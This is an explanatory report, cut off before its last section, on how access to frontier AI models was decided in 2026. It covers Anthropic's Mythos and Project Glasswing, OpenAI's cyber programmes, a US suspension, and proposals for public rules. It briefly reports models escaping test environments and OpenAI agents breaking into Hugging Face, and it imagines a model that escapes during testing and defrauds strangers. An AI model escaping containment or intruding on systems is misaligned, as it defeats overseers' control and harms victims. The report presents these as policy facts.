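# Public oversight and nationalisation of frontier AI developers: who should decide access to the strongest models

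## How access to the strongest AI models is decided

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Only a few companies, known as developers or labs, train such models, mainly because of the cost. Among them are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training a frontier model requires a vast number of specialised chips for weeks or months, in data centres that cost billions of dollars to build and power, and few engineers know how to manage a run of that size. The developer with the strongest model controls something nobody else can offer, but probably not for long. In its June 2026 announcement *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it expected many rivals to match its strongest model within six to twelve months.

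While the lead lasts, somebody has to decide who may use the model, when and for what. Developers long made these decisions largely by themselves. In 2026 the US government began to influence their choices and sometimes override them. That sharpened a dispute with four main positions: leaving the decisions with the companies, binding them by public rules, putting the models under national-security control, and taking the developers into public ownership.

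A developer has more control over access to a model it hosts than over one it publishes. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and whoever holds the file can run the model. A developer that hosts its model keeps the file on its own servers or a cloud company's, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can then screen requests, keep records, ban a user or switch the model off for everyone. Anthropic switched off two of its models for everyone on June 12, 2026, the day it received a US government directive against foreign access to them, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then copy the model, run it and retrain it, for instance to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The copies can't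 be recalled, so publication is more or less the only access decision the developer makes.

### The kinds of access decision

For a hosted model there are at least six choices, and a developer may make them at different times and for different reasons.

The most basic decision about access is whether to release a model at all. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It then released progressively larger versions, and published the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

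A developer that releases a model only to some people (a restricted release) must choose whom to admit. For example, the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), in force since October, set three tiers of access for security work. An independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie. The middle tier is for organisations that attack systems with permission to find their weak points, and they must provide evidence such as a professional accreditation or a record of discovered flaws. The top tier covers tests of power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for this tier, and an approved organisation gets at most 25 users.

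Developers also decide which uses to allow. On June 9 Anthropic launched the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and as Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security organisations. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a competing model on the outputs). When a classifier detects one, an older and weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 does not have the restrictions on hacking requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to catch many harmless questions too, and reported that they stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. For biologists, however, the older model had to answer most of their questions.

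The June suspension cut off every customer of two models at once, but a developer can also remove a single user. The verification programme's rules say Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days.

Limited computing capacity also leads to rationing, which is unrelated to danger but may matter more to an ordinary user than any safety rule. Anthropic expected more demand for Fable 5 than it could easily serve. Businesses that paid by volume had full access from the first day. Flat-rate plans were to include the model for two weeks, after which subscribers would pay extra for it until capacity allowed Anthropic to include it again. When the model came back on July 1 after the suspension, most subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, according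 to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The last choice a developer makes is what to keep for internal use, and this is the choice outsiders see least. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of this year's dispute, on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the announcement, records that the company held a 24-hour review before giving the model access to its internal systems, which it had not done for any earlier model. A company can use a model to write code and do research even when the public has no access to it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not yet speeding up AI research enough to pass the company's threshold of two years of progress in one year, but it was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model.

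### What Mythos Preview could do, and why Anthropic withheld it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model's skill at breaking into computers came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, not from training for that purpose. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who tested it for Anthropic, report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. It also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack overnight and found a complete one in the morning. This may be the most important result for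 decisions about access, because it means that a user no longer needs to be an expert to produce an attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently, and its results suggest that the danger was not just publicity. Companies have reasons to advertise the power of their products, and the software developer Daniel Stenberg called the restriction on access to the model an "amazingly successful marketing stunt", as Gizmodo reported. But AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would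 get into a well-defended system.

Anthropic withheld the model partly because finding a software flaw is useful both for repairing it and for exploiting it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can fix code before it ships. Attackers might do better in the short run, because old software is full of flaws and repairs take time. Giving the model to defenders first would let them make some of those repairs before other companies had anything similar. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs, and it did not want to offer the model to everyone without them.

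Anthropic's leaders used their own judgement in deciding to withhold Mythos Preview, since no rule required them to. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it will take as its models grow more capable, but Anthropic explained in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from that policy. It had judged the catastrophic risks the policy covers to be low. Different leaders with the same model and the same policy could therefore have released it.

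### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose them based on how much of the world depends on their code, and allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. This criterion is sensible enough, but it favours large American technology firms, some of which, including Amazon and Google, are investors in Anthropic.

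Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so most of the early work cost the partners nothing. After that, the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When Mythos 5 replaced the preview in June, Anthropic cut the prices to $10 and $50. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, which support software that anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

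In a progress report of May 22, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic had used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings there as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 1,094 were serious. By then Anthropic had passed an estimated 530 serious flaws on to maintainers, who had patched 75. So few were patched partly because the usual 90-day period for repairs had barely begun, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

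Some small maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme, but many encountered Glasswing mainly through a stream of bug reports. Partners had worked under terms that limited what they could tell outsiders about their findings. In May Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, wrote a letter objecting that no organisation should be contractually barred from warning others of urgent risks. Quartz (2026) reported the letter and Anthropic's decision to loosen the terms amid complaints that they disadvantaged smaller organisations.

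Civil society was largely absent too. Every launch partner that Anthropic named was a company, except the Linux Foundation. A test based on who maintains critical code excludes consumer groups, human rights organisations and most academic researchers almost by definition, even though they might want to examine the model or protect themselves from it.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme. Many came from fields that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. The company estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It said that more infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers would come next. The expansion brought the programme to about 200 organisations, but Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands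 of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

Anthropic also wrote on June 2 that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public and described the safeguards as robust enough. According to Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent weeks before the launch trying to break those safeguards, so the change was less abrupt than it looks. Still, an outsider could not have told from the two announcements what standard the safeguards had to meet or how close the company was to meeting it.

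### The long wait of the EU's cybersecurity agency

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* noted that the refusal came amid White House concerns about sharing Mythos more widely, and days after OpenAI had shared its own cyber model with EU authorities. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported that Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA because the invitation came at short notice.

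Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was ready on June 1 to let ENISA join Glasswing. A day later, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access. The US directive arrived ten days after that. The report was premature about ENISA, because on July 1 the European Commission confirmed that the invitation had not yet led to effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, but did not have the newer version 5.1. Lists of organisations "with access" therefore deserve some caution.

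### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI faced the same problem and relied more on checking users than on holding back models. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme already existed when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced the programme's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses the most sensitive abilities. A source told Axios that government bodies went through the same vetting as commercial customers (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026).

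By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a publicly known security flaw. An ordinary user of GPT-5.5 who asks for code that exploits the flaw gets a refusal or a safer alternative. A verified defender gets the code for use in a test environment, but the model refuses to try it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also try the code against a live target, and OpenAI offers it only to a smaller group under stronger checks. OpenAI did not intend this first version to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so a user who moves up a level mostly gains permission to do more with the model.

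Daybreak followed on May 12. Trusted Access lets vetted users find and fix flaws, while Daybreak is meant to help developers write safer software from the start, using OpenAI's coding assistant Codex (Turner, *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*, 2026). In August OpenAI began to supply its cyber models through security companies, which build them into services for their own customers (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The sum is ten times Anthropic's original credits, although it pays for more than model use.

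Hand-picking partners keeps the number of possible leaks small but leaves most defenders without access. Verification reaches far more people, but it fails if a vetted user is dishonest or loses control of an account, which is presumably why OpenAI requires stronger login security from members who use its most permissive models. Over the year Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's method. Its October programme takes applications from individuals as well as organisations, aims to answer the simplest ones within two days, and absorbs the Glasswing members into its top tier. The two companies now run fairly similar systems, in which each writes its own admission rules and judges applicants itself, except that the US government takes part in reviews for Anthropic's top tier.

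### Main events, April to December 2026

- **April 7:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, withholds it from the public and starts Project Glasswing.
- **April 14:** OpenAI widens Trusted Access for Cyber and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber.
- **May 7:** OpenAI sets out three levels of access and previews GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- **May 12:** OpenAI launches Daybreak.
- **June 2:** Anthropic adds about 150 organisations to Glasswing.
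- **June 2:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security.
- **June 9:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners.
- **June 12:** The US government issues an export control directive, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users.
- **June 26:** The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **June 30:** The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day.
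- **July 1:** Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports a request to OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.
- **August 10:** OpenAI expands access to its cyber models through security companies.
- **August 25:** ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a similar step by Anthropic and a $35 million credit fund for open-source developers.
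- **September 3:** OpenAI commits $1 billion to Daybreak for Frontline Defenders.
- **September:** The European Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.
- **October 6:** Anthropic opens its three-tier Cyber Verification Program.
- **November:** Anthropic introduces Mythos 5.2, which members of all three tiers can use.
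- **December 15:** Stricter login rules are due to take effect for the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme.

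## The case for leaving access decisions with the companies

Someone could support leaving access decisions with the companies because they think officials would choose worse or more slowly, and that companies suffer when they get it wrong. They don't have to believe that Anthropic or OpenAI always chooses well.

### Knowledge, speed and competition

A developer usually knows more about a new model than anyone else. Its staff ran the first tests and may have worked with the model for weeks before the public heard of it, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. An official deciding who may use the model would have to get much of the evidence from the company. Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know much more than they do. Ball, a fellow at the Mercatus Center and two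 other policy organisations, also doubts that Congress would pay for a regulator able to keep up. Both parties supported export controls on AI chips, yet the agency that enforces them was short of money and worked with outdated computer systems.

Outsiders can learn a lot if they get access, though. AISI measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability independently, and Ball concedes that the British and American safety institutes have hired able people. The companies' knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't show that they should make the final decision.

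Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In the June suspension, Anthropic took at most a day to switch Fable 5 off and at most a day to restore it, while the government took the eighteen days in between. This comparison slightly favours the companies, because switching a model off or on is easier than deciding whether it is safe enough to bring back, which may take anyone weeks.

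A company that makes bad decisions about access may lose customers or be sued. Ball expects developers to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell to large businesses, especially in regulated industries. Tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them or damage their property, almost certainly covers some harms from AI already, and judges can adapt it as real cases arise. But Ball doesn't trust it to govern how companies develop frontier models. Most cases are settled or dismissed and set no precedent, and only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims. Tort law is also meant for people who have suffered harm, so it probably offers little to a hospital or software maintainer that a developer has refused access.

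Rival developers may do more for people left without access. While ENISA was waiting for Mythos, OpenAI gave EU authorities its own cyber model. A developer that refuses too many customers loses them to a competitor. Competition does much less to prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model too early, since the company may gain customers by doing so. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that the race between developers is driving unsafe decisions.

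### Thierer on state control of communications

Adam Thierer, writing in June 2026 for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects AI companies under state control to behave as the airlines did under regulation, competing for officials' favour and using the rules to keep newcomers out. He draws on the history of communications technology, in which American governments owned the airwaves, licensed broadcasters and controlled prices and entry to the market. In Thierer's account, this protected regional and national monopolies and left consumers with fewer choices. He also cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to the board that regulated airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers, and he then worked with Congress to dismantle it.

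Thierer also argues that officials with power over an AI company would use it to influence its models' answers, because officials have used similar power over other companies. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and jokes by late-night hosts. The Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

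The broadcasting example is the more worrying of the two, because the broadcasters are private companies. Officials needed only the power to withhold a licence, and a government that licensed access to AI models would have a similar power. The history of competition applies less well to frontier AI. Thierer is thinking of thousands of entrepreneurs trying out ideas, whereas only a few companies can train a frontier model, with or without regulation. He also argues mainly against state ownership, including partial stakes. He objects to licensing and long reviews too, but accepts regulations that apply generally, so his argument allows some public rules on access.

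### Ball's market for private regulators

Ball wants an outside check on developers but doesn't want a single government regulator to provide it. He proposes several private regulators that compete with one another, an idea he takes largely from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, as Ball points out.)

A legislature, ideally Congress, would first create a commission. Some seats would go to officials, such as the director of the government's standards institute, and Congress and the president would fill the rest, preferably with people from outside government. The commission would license private bodies that had the necessary technical and legal skill and could show they were independent of the industry. It would investigate these bodies and periodically review their licences, but it would have no broad power to make its own rules.

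Each private regulator would publish safety and security standards, certify developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. Developers would join voluntarily to gain legal protection. If a customer used a certified developer's model to commit fraud or break into a network, the victims could not sue the developer in tort. Ball compares this to the protection phone companies have, since people cheated over the phone can't sue the phone company. Many industries with such protection are heavily regulated, and Ball would require AI developers to be certified in exchange for it.

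The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a system escapes during internal testing and defrauds strangers. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. Ball would also accept a weaker version in which the full protection ended above some level of damage, perhaps $500 million.

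Developers who can choose their regulator might all choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal would make that risky. A private regulator could withdraw protection from lawsuits from a developer that broke its standards, and the commission could revoke the regulator's licence if it ignored such violations or was otherwise negligent. Every developer under that regulator would then lose protection at once, so a disaster caused by one developer's model could expose the others to lawsuits even if they had done nothing wrong.

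Ball admits that revoking a private regulator's licence is a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. If most of the large developers had joined the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry at once, and a commission might be reluctant to do that. The private regulators would also need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people own shares in the companies. Ball suggests making them sell the shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

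The scheme might make developers more careful about what they release and how they monitor it. It would not oblige them to serve anyone.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The main form of self-regulation in the United States today is looser than Ball's. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos did not sign, though they attended the lunch where the others agreed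 to the accord.

The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
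4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The mention of hacking followed admissions by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got out of test environments.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force and sets no penalties. It leaves open turning the steps into law later, but Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of them or had promised to do so. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

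The original text also had no deadlines. A White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton has since tried to set some. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force met the six companies on December 3, and the White House published the agreed dates in a statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says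 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

All of this concerns the companies' internal safety controls. The accord has no rules on who must get access to a model, on what terms, or how a rejected applicant could appeal. A company could keep every promise in it and still deny any hospital, competitor or foreign government access to its best model.

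Earlier voluntary promises have a mixed record. President Biden's administration obtained promises from AI companies in 2023. A year later, *MIT Technology Review* found that the companies had made progress on security and on testing their own models, but had more to do on publicly reporting what the models could do. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would stand by their promises, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, 2024).

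### Conflicts of interest

A developer that decides whether to release its own model has a financial conflict of interest, because it has paid for the training run and earns little from a model it keeps to itself. The same conflict arises when companies write their own rules. In *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), Stan summarises reports that Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft, and that Huang helped gather support for it. Both men run companies that the accord is meant to restrain.

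Defenders can reply that companies sometimes hold back. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the open market, and OpenAI stopped its rollout in September when no law required it to. Defenders can also say that officials have their own interests, as Kahn found with the airlines. These are fair points, but an outsider can't tell how often a company looked at similar evidence and released the model anyway. Bias among officials also doesn't make companies less biased, so it is a reason to check both.

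Developers also choose among their own rivals and customers when they grant access. Project Glasswing gave two security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, early access to a tool that their smaller competitors could not get. Google, another launch partner, invests in Anthropic and competes with it. These choices don't show that Anthropic favoured its friends, and its stated criterion, the importance of a partner's code, would have led to many of the same names. But a developer with worse motives could have produced a similar list, and an excluded company would have had no way to discover those motives.

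Defenders answer that somebody has to choose who gets access while it is limited, and that a minister might well choose on political grounds. They also say exclusion is temporary, because another developer will soon sell a comparable model. That may satisfy an ordinary business that can wait or switch suppliers, but it is less reassuring to a security company that could lose its clients within six months, or to a power company that needs to find its software flaws before attackers do. A developer's access decisions matter most while it is alone in the lead, and competition protects customers least during that period.

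### What OpenAI asks of the government

Developers themselves don't ask for complete freedom. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on June 2, calls for democratic governments to set the rules and safeguards, and for no single company to decide the pace of AI development. OpenAI wants Congress to require yearly independent audits, reports of serious incidents, whistleblower protections and enforceable consequences for companies that don't comply. It also opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability, which conflicts with at least the broadest version of Ball's bargain.

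Some of this would suit OpenAI. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks, so the company would have one set of rules. Still, the blueprint goes well beyond the accord. Before public release, the most capable models would have to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that already tests models by agreement with developers. The requirement would begin once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. Each evaluation would have a legal deadline, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty.

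CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If a developer released a model that CAISI had found dangerous, the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response, but it could keep selling the model.

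## The case for public rules on who gets access

A safety review like the one OpenAI proposes can help decide whether a model is fit for release. It doesn't settle who should get a model that a developer releases only to some people. Critics of Project Glasswing have raised several objections to Anthropic's way of settling that, and together they make an argument for public rules:

1. Early access to a restricted model gives the people who have it a real advantage.
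2. The developer chooses those people, and it has commercial interests of its own.
3. Everyone else bears much of the risk that comes with exclusion.
4. An excluded organisation has no published criteria to meet and nobody independent to appeal to.
5. A public authority, or a body that answers to one, should therefore set the rules for access.

### How well the argument holds up

The ten thousand serious flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found by May are good evidence that early access helps, but how much it helps depends on the user. Stenberg, who called the restriction a marketing stunt, is the lead developer of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) reported that Mythos's first scan of curl found one problem of low severity, and attributed this to decades of careful engineering. The model would presumably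 find more in a project with fewer reviewers.

The advantage also fades. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites an AISI finding that the best open Chinese models trail the strongest closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. But a few months can still matter, as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, found in July. AI agents from OpenAI broke into its systems, and its staff asked frontier models to help analyse the intrusion. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run themselves.

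Developers no longer choose users entirely on their own. The government takes part in Anthropic's top-tier reviews, and *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that President Trump's June order lets developers work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early access. But official involvement doesn't amount to a public rule. Even a developer with no commercial bias would have to make political judgements, which no voter has chosen Anthropic's staff to make. One example is whether to give a powerful hacking tool to the cyber agency of a government that is becoming less democratic.

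Organisations without access to a restricted model are at risk because they can't repair flaws they don't know about. Glasswing's original limits on sharing findings made this worse. But the restriction also protects these organisations by keeping the model away from attackers, and when a partner repairs widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) opposes restricted access in general but concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos. Exclusion probably does the most harm to organisations that maintain their own software, because no partner is checking it for them.

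In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) object that labour unions and civil society groups were left out, because a model this capable could also affect elections and jobs. But a union with access to Glasswing could have done little besides scan code, so their complaint is really about who gets a say in the decisions.

The claim about criteria and appeals is now the most out of date. Anthropic originally chose Glasswing partners by how much depended on their code, and applicants couldn't tell from that what they had to prove. It now publishes fairly concrete requirements. For example, a security-testing firm applying for the middle tier can offer full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams as evidence. Meeting a requirement doesn't guarantee approval, but applicants now know what evidence to collect.

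Applicants still cannot appeal to anyone outside Anthropic, and the company does not promise to give reasons for a refusal. In June, ENISA learned that its invitation to Glasswing was no longer valid. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reported that at least some other participants still had the preview model, and that Anthropic gave no further explanation. At first, Fable 5 users who triggered the distillation classifier got answers from an older, weaker model without being told. Anthropic apologised after researchers complained, and made the switch visible on June 11.

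The argument is therefore strongest for rules that require reasons for access decisions and allow appeals. It also assumes that public rules would work better than the companies' own, which depends on who writes the public rules and how they enforce them.

### Published criteria and outside assessors

The federal programme for trusted partners had no public criteria on October 9, 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. The paper calls on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write and publish criteria after consulting the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The criteria would be "function-based", which presumably means they would depend on an organisation's work, not its size or connections.

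The Federation also wants an outside check on how the government decides which models the programme covers. The NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Under the plan, the Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already work on AI and cybersecurity for the government, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

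RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, wants shared standards for the companies' programmes as well. Its *Gatekeeping the Frontier* starts from the different reasons people need access: a government to assess a model, an independent evaluator to test its safety, and a defender to find flaws in their own systems. Today's access terms are often too vague for any of them. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, for instance, calls for evaluators to have "appropriate access" but doesn't define that phrase.

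RUSI would replace labels such as "trusted partner" with agreed levels that specify what a user can do with a model. It borrows from information security the principles that a user should get only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. RUSI applies the same test to the federal review, which can last up to 30 days. It asks whether a cyber check needs that long or 30 days was just the period the parties could agree on. Its plan covers more than the Federation's but leaves enforcement open. RUSI lists several forums that could do the work but acknowledges that none yet has responsibility for government access.

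### Independent bodies

Another approach is to move the decisions from individual developers to a new institution. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually be the best place for Glasswing's work.

*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a newsletter essay from Free Systems, proposes that such a body cover the whole industry, have its own board and funding, and make its own decisions. OpenAI could then join without accepting supervision by a competitor. The big cloud companies could put pressure on developers to join by refusing to carry models from those that hadn't. The essay's author helped design Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what people may post.

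The essay proposes enforcing the members' promises through Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it may be deceiving the public, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action. The online advertising industry already has a scheme of this kind, which has produced more than 120 compliance actions. Congress would not have to pass a new law. But the FTC could not use this approach against a developer that never joined, and it could enforce fair admission only if the code covered it. The essay is mostly about testing models before release, so someone would have to add rules on admission.

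In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis (2026), who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a single standards body for the United States. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokers under federal oversight. Unlike Ball's private regulators, which would compete for developers, this body would have no rivals. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source software, and the industry would probably provide most of its funding.

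The body Hassabis proposes would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models and update them regularly. At first, developers would voluntarily submit those models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including open-weight and foreign ones, would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the US market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. The Economist, which favours a similar regulator, complained that the government was making up rules as it went along to control access to new models. Hassabis's plan would make the testing more predictable, but it has no rule on which users should get a model that is too dangerous to release to everyone.

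Scorah and Petras want workers and watchdogs to take part when companies make these decisions. They say workers and watchdogs are left out partly because the groups that scrutinise AI are small, scattered and short of money. They propose that funders pool their grants, that the groups write a common policy plan, and that secure channels connect worried employees with journalists and state attorneys general. This might make the groups harder to ignore, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to include them. It would be simpler to reserve seats for them on an independent board.

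### Making restrictions matter less

Even better admission rules would exclude some people. In response, the Stimson Center proposes relying less on restrictions and spending more on defence. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models lag the frontier by six to nine months, so a model as capable as Mythos will soon be available to anyone, whatever rules Anthropic sets. The centre would use that time to speed up software repairs and strengthen infrastructure, and it criticises the Trump administration for proposing a $700 million cut to CISA's 2027 budget. It also wants the government to keep supporting open models, which outsiders can inspect and adapt.

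This argument is persuasive about the long run, but less helpful for the months before an equivalent model appears, when Anthropic hoped defenders would get ahead. Repairs also take people and time, as the backlog among Glasswing's maintainers showed.

Leading developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation by Chinese companies. To widen distribution, the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes granting this protection only to developers that promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Many companies could then host the models, and competition among them would push prices towards the cost of the computing.

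The institute admits that suitable models lie in a narrow range. They would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so advanced that they revealed a developer's secrets. These requirements almost certainly rule out the strongest model at any given time, so people without access to it would still have to wait.

### What existing laws require

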